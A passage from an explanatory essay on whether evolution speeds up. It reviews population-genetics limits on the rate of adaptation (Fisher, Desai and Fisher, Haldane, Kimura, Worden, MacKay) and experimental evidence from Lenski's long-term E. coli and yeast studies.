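Geologists sometimes call the period from about 1.8 to 0.8 billion years ago the "boring billion" because the climate and ocean chemistry seem to have changed little and life stayed mostly microscopic. This does not refute hyperbolic growth, because Korotayev's formula for Modis's list predicts fewer than two milestones for the whole period.

The gap between the origin of eukaryotes and the great changes of the late Proterozoic, which Watson puts at a billion years or more, is harder to explain if evolvability determines the rate of evolution. Eukaryotes had a new kind of cell, larger genomes than prokaryotes and, at some point, sex. If the new cell made evolution much faster, something else must have delayed its effects, such as low oxygen or the need for another improbable step.

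Part of the delay may come from uncertain dates. The oldest fossils that look like eukaryotes are about 1.65 billion years old, but some may belong to extinct side branches that lacked features all living eukaryotes share. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually, and the oldest recognisable fossils of its descendants are only about 1.05 billion years old. If that ancestor lived shortly before them, animals took closer to half a billion years to appear. Knoll found that the turnover of microscopic species increased at about the time of those fossils. That would fit a single increase in the speed of evolution, caused by sex or some other feature of the modern eukaryotic cell, but the ancestor may have lived hundreds of millions of years earlier.

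## What limits the speed of natural selection?

Even if a lineage gets better at producing useful variants, selection still has to spread each one through the population. Population genetics, the mathematical theory of how variants spread, describes limits on how fast this can happen. Its standard models allow a steady pace and one-time increases, but they give no reason to expect the pace to keep rising exponentially.

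### Selection uses up variation

In 1930 the British statistician Ronald Fisher stated his fundamental theorem of natural selection. In modern terms, the rate at which selection raises a population's average fitness equals the heritable variance in fitness at that moment. If all members have the same fitness, or differ only by luck, selection can't raise that average.

In a population of two types, one of which grows 1% faster per generation, the variance in fitness is 0.01² × p(1 − p), where p is the faster type's share of the population. Average fitness then rises by 1 millionth per generation when p is 1%, by 25 millionths when p is 50%, and by 1 millionth again when p is 99%. Once the slower type has gone, the variance is zero and improvement stops until new mutations arise.

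A large variance doesn't guarantee progress either. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and in a well-adapted population they cause much of the variance. Selection may then only offset the damage that mutation does in each generation.

*Information Geometry (Part 16)* (Baez, 2017) restates the theorem in terms of information. The square of the rate at which a population gains information equals the variance of its fitness, so doubling the rate takes four times the variance. In either version, adaptation can speed up exponentially only if the heritable variance in fitness also grows exponentially.

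### When useful mutations are rare

How much variance a population can maintain depends on how often useful mutations arise and what happens to them. Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher worked this out for asexual populations in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (2007). Their model has three quantities: the population size N, the rate U at which useful mutations arise per individual per generation, and the fitness gain s from each mutation. Fitness here means the rate of exponential growth, so the gains from successive mutations add up.

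In a small population, useful mutations arise one at a time. There are NU of them per generation, but most die out by chance while they are still rare, and only a share of about s survives. Each survivor eventually takes over and raises fitness by s, so the speed of adaptation is

v = NU × s × s = NUs²

Suppose a population has 1,000 individuals (N), beneficial mutations arise at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per individual per generation (U), and each raises fitness by 1% (s = 0.01). A beneficial mutation then becomes established about once every 10,000 generations and takes only a few hundred more to become common. Fitness rises by 0.1% per thousand generations. A population twice as large would adapt twice as fast, because it would produce twice as many mutations.

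### When useful mutations compete

This proportionality ends when new useful mutations arise before earlier ones have finished spreading. With the same U and s, this happens in populations above roughly 20,000. If two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, the two lineages compete, and at least one of the mutations is usually lost. The winning lineage has often gained a second or third useful mutation while its first was still spreading.

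Desai and Fisher calculate the speed from the lead q, the number of useful mutations by which the fittest individuals are ahead of the average. The argument has three steps:

1. The fittest group grows at a rate of about qs at first, and more slowly as the rest of the population catches up. By the time it has become common, average fitness has risen by qs. The average therefore moves at a speed of about (qs)²/[2 ln(Ns)].
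2. Meanwhile, new mutations among the fittest individuals extend the lead. A larger lead means faster growth and so more mutations, and the front moves at about qs²/ln(s/U).
3. The lead stays constant when the two speeds are equal, which gives q ≈ 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U).

A more careful calculation gives the same lead and a slightly lower speed:

v ≈ s²[2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / ln²(s/U)

The table applies this formula with s = 0.01 and U = 10⁻⁵. The last column shows NUs², the predicted speed if mutations never competed.

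| Population size | Lead (mutations) | Gain in fitness per 1,000 generations | Gain without competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2.7 | 2.4% | 100% |
| 10⁹ | 4.7 | 5.3% | 100,000% |
| 10¹² | 6.7 | 8.2% | 100,000,000% |

A population a million times as large adapts only 3.4 times as fast. It has a million times as many useful mutations, but nearly all of them occur in individuals whose descendants will lose to those of the fittest group. The extra size helps only indirectly, because the fittest group needs longer to take over a larger population, which gives it time to get further ahead.

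The size of each benefit, s, matters far more than population size. In the population of a million, doubling s from 1% to 2% makes adaptation 3.5 times as fast, a slightly larger speedup than the millionfold increase in population produces. Increasing U tenfold makes adaptation 2.7 times as fast.

These speeds don't hold for all organisms. The model assumes that reproduction is asexual, that all useful mutations have the same benefit and don't affect one another's benefits, and that harmful mutations can be ignored. It also assumes that useful mutations never run out, but even with this unlimited supply, adaptation settles at a constant speed if N, U and s stay the same.

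The model also shows how easily a calculation can produce a false acceleration. Desai and Fisher note that the front speeds up toward infinity if one leaves out chance and treats the population as a continuous quantity. Such a calculation includes tiny fractions of extremely fit individuals, which then multiply exponentially, whereas a real population contains either one such individual or none. The combinatorial model in the previous section had a similar flaw, since its infinite rate of innovation appeared only when time was continuous.

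A constant v implies one kind of exponential growth. Because v measures growth rates, a steady gain of 2.4% per thousand generations doubles the number of offspring per generation, compared with the ancestor under the same conditions, about every 29,000 generations. As with Haldane's horse teeth, the level grows exponentially at a constant proportional rate, whereas Kurzweil's law requires that rate to rise too.

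Competition also makes it harder to improve several parts of an organism at once. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) applies Desai and Fisher's result to organisms made of separate modules. If all useful mutations have the same benefit, each module's share of the total gain equals its share of the useful mutations. According to the formula, if an asexual population of a million acquires a second module that can be improved in as many ways as the first, total adaptation speeds up by about 31%, but the first module improves about a third more slowly.

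### What sex changes

Sex reduces this competition through recombination, as Ronald Fisher and the American geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out around 1930.

*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* reports this effect in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In lines that could not recombine, useful mutations clearly interfered with one another. Mutations in a gene called *spoT* gave an advantage of about 9.4% over the ancestral strain, but a much smaller one over bacteria of the same generation that lacked them, because those bacteria had since acquired other useful mutations.

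Recombination lets a large population use more of its mutations. The gain is greatest when many useful mutations are spreading at once and small when they arise one at a time.

### The cost of replacing a gene

A different line of research asks how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with another. In 1957 Haldane considered a population whose environment changes, so that a formerly rare variant becomes the better one. If the others die at an extra rate s, and the favoured variant has a share p, the extra deaths in each generation amount to s(1 − p) of the population. For organisms with one copy of each gene, the share changes as dp/dt = sp(1 − p). Adding up the deaths from the starting share p₀ gives

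total deaths / population size = ln(1/p₀)

The total number of deaths needed for one gene variant to replace another does not depend on the strength of selection, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but for fewer generations. For a variant that starts at one in a million, the total is 13.8 times the population size. In organisms with two copies of each gene, it is about twice as high if each copy has the same effect. Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical figure and supposed that a species could withstand losing about a tenth of its members to this selection each generation. A replacement would then take 30/0.1 = 300 generations on average. Nunney describes this as a limit on the long-term rate of adaptive evolution.

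Biologists have disputed what the limit applies to. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* objects that the calculation assumes hard selection, in which less fit individuals die whatever happens to their competitors. In soft selection, individuals compete for a fixed number of places. If an oak drops a thousand acorns in a clearing with room for one tree, 999 must die, and selection only influences which one survives. *Natural selection and gene substitution* defends Haldane's calculation and argues that it gives meaningful results for growing, shrinking and stable populations if it is applied to the proportions of genes rather than their numbers.

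The evolutionary biologist Joseph Felsenstein argued that the cost of selection comes from environmental change. When a useful new mutation spreads in a stable environment, no individual is worse off than before, and the population becomes better able to bear later costs. But if the environment changes too quickly, the population goes extinct rather than replacing its genes more slowly. In this interpretation, Haldane's figure is a limit on how fast the environment can change without driving a species extinct, and has little bearing on how fast the species could improve in a stable one. For conservation, Nunney concludes that linking small populations into a larger one can allow them to adapt to changes they could not survive separately.

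The number of deaths required also depends on whether one death can count toward more than one gene replacement. When an animal with poor eyesight and weak immunity dies, the population loses its copies of the genes behind both disadvantages. Selection can therefore replace many genes at once with fewer deaths than it would need to replace them one at a time.

### Bits per generation

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura converted Haldane's cost into information. He defined genetic information by how unlikely a result would be by chance. A variant that starts at a share p₀ and takes over adds log₂(1/p₀) bits, so one that starts at one in a thousand adds about 10 bits. Dividing this by the cost, ln(1/p₀), gives 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits per unit of cost. Kimura estimated the cost at 0.199 per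 generation, which allows about 0.29 bits per generation. He put the total since the Cambrian began at around 10⁸ bits. That total assumes a constant rate of evolution, so it can't be evidence about acceleration.

In 1995 the British researcher Robert Worden derived a similar limit from the number of offspring. If each pair has n offspring and two survive, selection can at most choose one in n/2, which is worth

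log₂(n/2) bits per generation

The limit is therefore 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. Worden (2022) restates the argument in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* and explains what the bits measure. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. It also gains one bit if the standard deviation of its body weight falls from 10 to 5 kilograms. The limit applies to long-term averages, so evolution can be faster over short periods. If moles lost their eyes through a single genetic switch and kept the other genes for making them, reversing the switch could restore a complex organ within a few generations.

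Worden infers that the human brain contains very little new design. Its rapid growth took about 2 million years, less than 1% of the time animal brains have been evolving. At a few bits per generation, it could have gained at most a few percent in design information over that period, so most of the growth must have come from more circuits of the same kinds. If Worden is right, brain size can accelerate, as it did in the human lineage, without design information accumulating any faster.

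The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, each organism had a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and its fitness was the number of good bits. In each generation the population doubled and the less fit half died. The population gained up to about 1 bit per generation without sex and on the order of √G bits with it.

Selection can work faster in sexual populations than in asexual ones because variation returns more quickly. In random genomes with 100 million bits, the number of good bits varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the half of the population with the fewest good bits raises the average by about 4,000. Asexual offspring closely resemble their parents, so selection soon uses up these differences, and further gains depend on new mutations. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the genomes and restores much of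 the variation.

Even this very fast evolution slows down as the share f of good bits approaches 1, because the standard deviation is about √(Gf(1 − f)). The population improves at 60% of its original speed when 90% of the bits are good, and at 20% when 99% are good.

Worden rejects MacKay's result because he thinks genes don't contribute to fitness independently. A chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes, and a protein may fail to fold if a few of its parts are wrong. This is a strong objection to applying the model to every letter in a genome, but it doesn't rule out fast evolution in general. If genes multiply one another's effects, the logarithms of those effects still add. And traits such as height depend on thousands of variants, each with a small, roughly additive effect.

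Worden also considers an innovation that needs 40 bits of new information and raises fitness by 20%. He divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each with a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the whole innovation takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. He argues that sex can't make a variant with a given advantage spread faster. But sex can let hundreds of variants in different genes spread at the same time, and MacKay's higher speed depends on this.

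A 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, has the same problem. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he combined a limit of 1 bit per generation with the mammalian rate of copying errors, about 10⁻⁸ per DNA letter, and concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes. He assumed that each death removes only one harmful mutation. A computer simulation contradicted his result. Individuals with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so one death can remove several mutations, as a summary on LessWrong explains.

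### A more general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that applies with or without sex. They measure information by comparing what selection makes likely with what would be likely without it. If a gene has two variants that would be equally common without selection, and selection makes one of them almost certain, the gain is one bit. Their bound is

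information gained per generation ≤ kNC

N is the population size, and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents.

In a population of N, this limit can be N times as high as Kimura's or Worden's, whose calculations left out chance. In a population of 100, for example, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1% chance of spreading to every member by drift. Selection strong enough to make a mutation's spread certain adds log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits of information at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Selection that only slightly raises the 1% chance adds far less information, but the cost falls even more, so it can add up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Selection is therefore most efficient when it acts weakly on many genes.

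The limit is 600 bits per generation for an effective population size of 10,000 (the size that determines the strength of drift), two selected parents and a cost of 0.03. At that rate, selection could specify 10% of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and therefore less efficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

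| Bound | Most that selection can achieve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | one replacement per 300 generations | hard selection, and separate deaths for each gene |
| Kimura | about 0.29 bits per generation | Haldane's kind of cost, no role for chance |
| Worden | log₂(n/2) bits per generation | information counted in traits, no role for chance |
| MacKay, asexual | about 1 bit per generation | independent effects, half of all offspring die |
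| MacKay, sexual | around √G bits per generation | the same, with frequent recombination and many variable genes |
| Hledík and colleagues | kNC bits per generation | reached only if selection on each gene is weak |

The limits differ by orders of magnitude, so theory has not shown that evolution is slow. But none of them rises by itself, and even the highest rises only if the population or its variation in fitness grows.

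Some selection is also needed just to maintain what earlier selection produced, because mutations keep damaging it. The more there is to maintain, the more selection this takes. In simulations by Hledík and colleagues, populations eventually stopped gaining information even though selection continued, because all of the selection went into preventing losses.

### Smaller gains near an optimum

Useful mutations become rarer as a population adapts. Ronald Fisher compared this to focusing a microscope. If the image is badly out of focus, a random turn of a knob has almost an even chance of improving it, but if the image is nearly sharp, all but the smallest turns make it worse. For an organism with many traits, the chance that a random mutation is useful depends on

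x = r√n / (2d)

where r is the size of the mutation, n the number of traits and d the distance from the best possible combination. The table shows what happens each time the distance is halved.

| Distance from the optimum | x | Chance that the mutation is useful |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.5 | 31% |
| d/2 | 1 | 16% |
| d/4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| d/8 | 4 | 0.003% |

Smaller mutations still have a fair chance of helping, but they bring smaller benefits. In Desai and Fisher's formula, halving the benefit s from 1% to 0.5% in a population of a million slows adaptation by a factor of 3.4. Experiments with bacteria and yeast have measured a slowdown of this kind. Complexity may also slow adaptation, because x grows with the number of traits. An organism with four times as many traits as another has the same chance of a useful mutation as the simpler one would have at half the distance from the optimum.

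A change in the environment can move the optimum away from a population's current traits and make large improvements possible again. Adaptation then speeds up temporarily, which fits the bursts of rapid change in the fossil record.

### Why mutation rates don't keep rising

A higher mutation rate supplies more of the mutations that adaptation needs, but also more harmful ones, and selection usually favours more accurate copying. The geneticist Michael Lynch argues that genetic drift eventually stops this improvement. Suppose a better copying enzyme would raise fitness by one part in a million. Selection can favour it in a population with an effective size of 100 million, but at an effective size of 10,000, chance has far more influence on whether it spreads. Large populations should therefore evolve lower mutation rates than small ones.

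Large populations produce more new mutations, but part of this advantage disappears because their members tend to copy DNA more accurately. *E. coli* makes roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per DNA letter per generation, and humans make about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. If their effective population sizes are around 100 million and 10,000, the bacterial population is 10,000 times as large but produces only about 170 times as many new mutations per letter each generation.

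Harmful mutations also slow adaptation directly, though perhaps not by much. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulated populations of 20,000 with two new harmful mutations per individual. Many slightly harmful mutations spread through the population by chance, but far fewer useful ones with larger effects could make up for them. Fitness still rose over most of the plausible range of benefits.

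### Neutral change keeps its own pace

In 1968 Kimura proposed that neutral changes, which have no effect on fitness, make up most molecular evolution. Their rate follows from a short calculation. If neutral mutations arise at a rate μ per individual, a population of N gets Nμ of them per generation. Each has a chance of 1/N of eventually taking over by drift. The rate of replacement is therefore

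Nμ × 1/N = μ

Population size doesn't affect the rate of neutral change, because a larger population has more neutral mutations but each is proportionally less likely to take over. Better organs and stronger competition don't affect this rate either, so there is no reason to expect neutral change to accelerate unless the mutation rate rises.

Measured in years, neutral change slows down if generations get longer and the mutation rate per generation stays the same. An increase from 5 to 25 years would cut the yearly rate to a fifth. (The real drop is smaller, because older parents pass on more mutations.)

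### Generation time and the human lineage

Longer generations also slow adaptation. A 2.4% gain over a thousand generations takes less than three years if each generation lasts a day, and 25,000 years if each lasts 25 years. Large animals also tend to have smaller populations than small ones, which reduces their supply of useful mutations.

The lineage that the milestone lists follow generally moved toward longer generations and smaller populations, and both changes should have slowed its adaptation per year. Sex and a richer supply of useful variants may have compensated, but any speed-up along the lineage would need an explanation of this kind.

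### When rivals improve too

Adaptation can also continue at full speed without any lasting gain, as in Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis. If foxes and hares both become 10% faster, about as many hares escape as before. In general, if selection raises average fitness at a rate v, and rivals, parasites and other changes in the environment lower it at a rate δ, the net change is

v − δ

A population's growth rate must average close to zero over long periods, because otherwise the population would grow without limit or die out. Fitness measured against an ancestor in the same conditions may therefore rise for millions of years while the number of surviving offspring per parent stays near one.

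An arms race can make evolution faster than it would be in a stable environment, because each side keeps moving the other's optimum and useful mutations don't become as scarce. But the race doesn't speed up indefinitely, because the variance in fitness still limits each side's response, and a species that falls too far behind goes extinct. Physical trade-offs also limit particular races. Longer, lighter legs may make a hare faster, but they break more easily.

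### What would have to keep growing

In Desai and Fisher's formula, every tenfold increase in population size N adds the same amount to the speed of adaptation, so the speed rises only linearly when the population grows exponentially. Starting from a million individuals, with s = 0.01 and U = 10⁻⁵, the speed first doubles at about 300 million. It doubles again at 30 trillion, a third time at 3 × 10²³ and a fourth at 3 × 10⁴³, which is far more than the roughly 10³⁰ microbes of all kinds on Earth.

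Other quantities could raise the speed more effectively, but each has its own limits.

| What would have to grow | Effect on the speed of adaptation | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutations that are useful | a tenfold rise makes it about 2.7 times as fast in the example above | it can't exceed 100% and falls near an optimum |
| Benefit of each useful mutation | doubling it makes adaptation about 3.5 times as fast | benefits shrink as organisms improve |
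| Number of variable genes, with sex | in MacKay's model, four times as many genes double the speed | more genes suffer more copying errors |
| Generations per year | proportional | cells need time to divide and bodies need time to grow |

Theory allows a long acceleration. A lineage that spreads into new habitats, or evolves a new kind of cell, may have many large improvements available, and then evolve quickly until it has used most of them. For the pace to rise without end, such opportunities would have to keep getting larger or more frequent. The standard equations treat these opportunities as an input, so they can't show that this will happen.

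## Does adaptation speed up or slow down in experiments?

Microbes pass through thousands of generations in a few years, so researchers can use them to measure whether large improvements keep becoming available. Researchers can also freeze the ancestors and revive them later to compare early and late periods. Because these periods are of equal length, rate-time scaling can't distort the result as it does with fossils.

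### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Each population lives in 10 millilitres of a weak glucose solution at 37°C. Every day a researcher moves 1% of the culture into fresh solution, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold. That takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 doublings, or about 2,400 generations a year. The bacteria reproduce asexually and receive no genes from outside. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the populations reached generation 82,500 in November 2025.

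To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain and let them compete in the same solution. The competitors differ in a harmless marker that makes their colonies red or white, so colony counts before and after show how much each has grown. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates:

w = ln(final number / initial number) for the evolved bacteria ÷ the same for the ancestor

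Suppose the ancestor and the evolved bacteria start in equal numbers and the mixture grows 100-fold. If w is 1.5, the ancestor has grown about 31-fold and the evolved bacteria about 169-fold.

### Gains that shrink but don't stop

Fitness rose quickly at first. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes step-like gains over the first 2,000 generations or so, when single mutations brought large benefits, and a substantial slowdown later. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski asked whether fitness was approaching a ceiling. They fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, and Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the formulas for the average population, with t in generations:

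power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

curve with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

The second curve levels off at 1.70, while the power law has no upper limit. (Biologists call the second curve hyperbolic, but it is unrelated to the explosive growth in Korotayev's formula.) Both fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. It also predicted later fitness accurately from the first 20,000 generations alone, whereas the second curve predicted too little improvement.

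The table shows when the power law reaches each level of fitness.

| Fitness relative to the ancestor | Generation | Generations since the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 340 | 340 |
| 1.2 | 1,130 | 790 |
| 1.3 | 2,880 | 1,750 |
| 1.4 | 6,510 | 3,630 |
| 1.5 | 13,670 | 7,160 |
| 1.6 | 27,150 | 13,480 |
| 1.7 | 51,560 | 24,410 |
| 1.8 | 94,270 | 42,710 |

Each gain of 0.1 takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so the bacteria's own milestones look like Kurzweil's chart in reverse.

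Differentiating the power law shows how strongly success slows further progress:

dw/dt ∝ w^(1 − 1/0.095) = w^(−9.5)

If fitness x changes as dx/dt = kx^q, exponential growth has q = 1, but here q is about −9.5. A population that is 10% fitter than another improves only 40% as fast, and at a fitness of 1.7 a population improves at about 1/160 of its starting rate.

The choice of scale matters here too, because w compares growth rates rather than numbers of descendants. In the time the ancestor multiplies 100-fold, bacteria with fitness w multiply 100ʷ-fold. According to the power law, this factor rises from 100 to about 820 in the first 10,000 generations, then by another 470 or so in the next 10,000, and by about 360 between generations 50,000 and 60,000. The gains still shrink, but much more slowly than they do in w. If the formula continued to hold, they would start to grow after about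 400,000 generations, though not in proportion to the level already reached.

Lenski and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 generations that Wiser's team had not used. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, taken from nine of the twelve populations. They used a strain from generation 40,000 as the reference instead of the ancestor. Because that strain was a closer match, the competitions could run for three days and reveal smaller differences.

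Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted a gain of 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling only 1.3%. Even from that curve's own value of 1.63 at generation 40,000, a 5.1% gain would bring fitness to 1.71, slightly above the supposed ceiling.

The observed fitness gain was also somewhat larger than the power law predicted, and it did not visibly slow during this period. Fitness rose by 2.4% in the first 10,000 generations and 2.7% in the next 10,000, a difference well within the range of chance.

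Whether adaptation appears to slow down could depend on how fitness is defined. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare Lenski's measure, which counts growth per generation of the ancestor, with one that counts it per daily cycle. In a simulation with invented but plausible changes in growth, the daily measure levelled off early while Lenski's kept rising. In their reanalysis of the real data, both measures showed the same long-term trend but ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every date. The overall slowdown is therefore much better supported than comparisons between individual populations.

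### Steady change in the genome

The bacteria's DNA has not stabilized in the same way. In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues reported sequencing all twelve populations through 60,000 generations. Useful mutations were still competing and spreading late in the experiment, when each brought only a small gain. In most populations, two lineages also coexisted for long periods.

*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* reanalyses these sequences for six populations that kept a low mutation rate. Early mutations were concentrated in relatively few genes. The effective number of genes under selection rose from about 55 at the start to about 85 by generation 17,500, then stayed roughly constant. Fitness gains slowed sharply at about the same time. One explanation is that selection first improved the few functions where mutations brought the largest gains, and once these were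 no longer far behind the rest, it acted on many functions at once, with less to gain from each.

This timing fits a rival to the power law, the "two-epoch" hypothesis, in which rapid but shrinking gains give way to slower, steadier progress. Under the power law, adaptation would keep slowing down, so fitness would eventually fall below the level reached by steady progress. The measurements up to generation 60,000 can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because the power law predicts that the gain per 10,000 generations will shrink by only 0.4 percentage points over the last two intervals. Neither hypothesis includes a sustained acceleration.

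### Citrate and high mutation rates

The solution in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to do so by generation 31,500. The citrate eaters had a large food supply to themselves, and the population grew several-fold.

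Blount and colleagues restarted the population from frozen samples of different ages to see whether the ability to eat citrate would evolve again. No citrate eaters appeared among about 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations, but some appeared from later samples. Earlier mutations had therefore made the innovation more likely, and this kind of feedback could speed evolution up. But one such innovation in twelve populations and more than 80,000 generations cannot show whether innovations are becoming more frequent.

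The standard fitness tests don't work on bacteria that eat citrate, so Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their 2015 analysis. Their result covers how bacteria improve at living on glucose but doesn't cover the evolution of citrate use, the experiment's most striking innovation.

About half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates after defects arose in their DNA repair. The model that Wiser and colleagues used to explain the power law predicted that populations with high rates from early on would gain fitness faster, and they did. The advantage was modest between generations 40,000 and 60,000, when fitness rose by an average of 5.9% in the three high-rate populations tested and 4.7% in the other six. Most of that difference came from one population. This agrees with the theory that when useful mutations are more plentiful, most of them are lost in competition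 with one another.

### Less fit yeast gains faster

In Lenski's experiment, fitness and time increase together, so it is hard to tell which one slows adaptation. Yeast experiments separate the two by starting with strains that differ in fitness.

In 2014 Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues compared how quickly closely related strains of baker's yeast adapted. According to *Meeting Report on Experimental Approaches to Evolution and Ecology Using Yeast*, the strains' useful mutations came at random from a common pool, but the fitter strains adapted significantly more slowly. The same mutation helped a fitter strain less, a pattern biologists call diminishing returns. This made the gains in fitness predictable even though the specific mutations were not.

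Later experiments repeated the test on a larger scale. *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast* used 230 founders from a cross between a laboratory strain and a wine strain. The researchers evolved four populations from each founder in each of two environments (1,840 populations in all) for 500 generations. The founders differed widely in how fast their descendants adapted.

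Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, tracked more than 18,000 populations descended from strains that each lacked one gene. Starting fitness and diminishing returns predicted almost all of the variation in how the populations adapted. This suggests that, at least over short periods, individual genes have little effect on how well yeast adapts beyond their effect on starting fitness.

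Measurement error can exaggerate this pattern. If researchers underestimate a founder's fitness by two percentage points, its descendants will seem to have gained two points more than they did. Founders that look unfit will then seem to improve faster even if every population gains the same amount. Repeated measurements reduce the problem, and using one measurement of starting fitness to predict the gain and a separate one to calculate it would avoid it. Measurement error of this kind can't explain why a known mutation has a smaller effect when researchers put it into a fitter strain.

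### Why returns diminish

A mutation's effect often depends on the organism's other mutations, a dependence geneticists call epistasis. *Does adaption require a complex symphony* (Udekwu and Marx, 2026) describes diminishing returns as a general trend in this dependence, known as global epistasis.

Adaptation could slow down even if each mutation's effect didn't depend on which others were present, because the most beneficial mutations would tend to spread first and leave smaller ones for later. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared several explanations for the slowdown with 50,000 generations of Lenski's data and found that a slowing fitness curve alone is barely enough to distinguish them.

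*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* provides more direct evidence. Couce, Limdi and colleagues inserted pieces of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of bacteria from different dates in Lenski's experiment. Such insertions usually disable a gene. They then grew all the mutants together and measured which became more common. The table shows the results for one population.

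| Bacteria from generation | Share of insertions that helped | Share that harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| 2,000 | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| 15,000 | 3.2% | 19.6% |

Useful mutations became rarer, but some mutations became useful that had not been before. Only 5.9% of the insertions that helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000, and most of the insertions that helped at generation 2,000 would have been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Couce and colleagues suggest that many useful mutations become redundant because they affect the same process. For example, once one mutation has shut down an unneeded function, a second that does the same has no benefit. Earlier changes also make other mutations useful, which helps explain how fitness could keep rising for tens of thousands of generations.

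The falling share of useful mutations accounts for only a small part of the slowdown. If all useful mutations became rarer in the same proportion as these insertions between generations 2,000 and 15,000, adaptation in a population of a million would slow by about 10% under Desai and Fisher's formula. Under the power law, adaptation slows almost sixfold over the same period. Most of the slowdown must therefore come from smaller benefits from useful mutations, to which the formula is much more sensitive.

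It is less clear why benefits should shrink so regularly. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* (Reddy and Desai, 2021) shows that this can happen without any special mechanism whenever many genes influence a trait and affect one another's contributions. For example, fitness might be the sum of 100 contributions, and a mutation might replace ten of them with random new values. In an average organism, the new values are about as good as the old ones. In a very fit organism, chance and selection have already made most contributions unusually good, so the new values are worse on average.

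Experiments partly support this. In 2022 Christopher Bakerlee and colleagues built yeast strains with every combination of ten mutations and found that the general trends arose from many specific interactions between the mutations. But the same idea implies that harmful mutations do more damage in fitter organisms, and the evidence on this conflicts. An earlier yeast study found this pattern among hybrids of two strains, whereas Couce and colleagues found no general change over 50,000 generations in how much harm mutations did.

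### Fresh starts

Lenski's bacteria live in the same conditions every day, which may be why they improve so slowly now. In another experiment, *E. coli* became 56% fitter within 1,000 generations when nitrogen instead of carbon limited their growth (*Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*). Populations kept in Lenski's usual solution for as long did not improve significantly. Lenski's own populations took at least 20,000 generations to become 56% fitter.

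*Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations* describes six populations whose fitness rose rapidly for about 500 generations in an unfamiliar solution, then mostly levelled off. Their fitness rose rapidly again when the researchers moved them back to glucose. A change of environment can restart fast adaptation, as theory predicts.

Such restarts would add up to long-term acceleration only if populations adapted faster to each new environment than to the last. Testing this would require many unfamiliar environments in random order, and control populations to show that the later environments were not just easier. The bacteria that Barnett and colleagues forced to switch cellulose production on and off did adapt faster over time, but they faced the same two conditions repeatedly.

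Other species could also keep supplying new opportunities. Lenski started each flask with a single strain, so the bacteria have no predators and no other species whose waste or remains they could eat. But they are still part of one another's environment. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* examined five mutations that were useful early in the experiment, alone and in pairs, and found that their advantage depended on how common they already were. This could help several lineages coexist and evolve in response to one another, though their community is still very small compared with that of a pond.

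The experiment is also far too short to observe a change like the origin of the eukaryotic cell. At 25 years per generation, its 82,500 generations would take about 2 million years. That is long enough to test whether ordinary adaptation speeds up by itself, and in these flasks it doesn't.

### Evolution in computers

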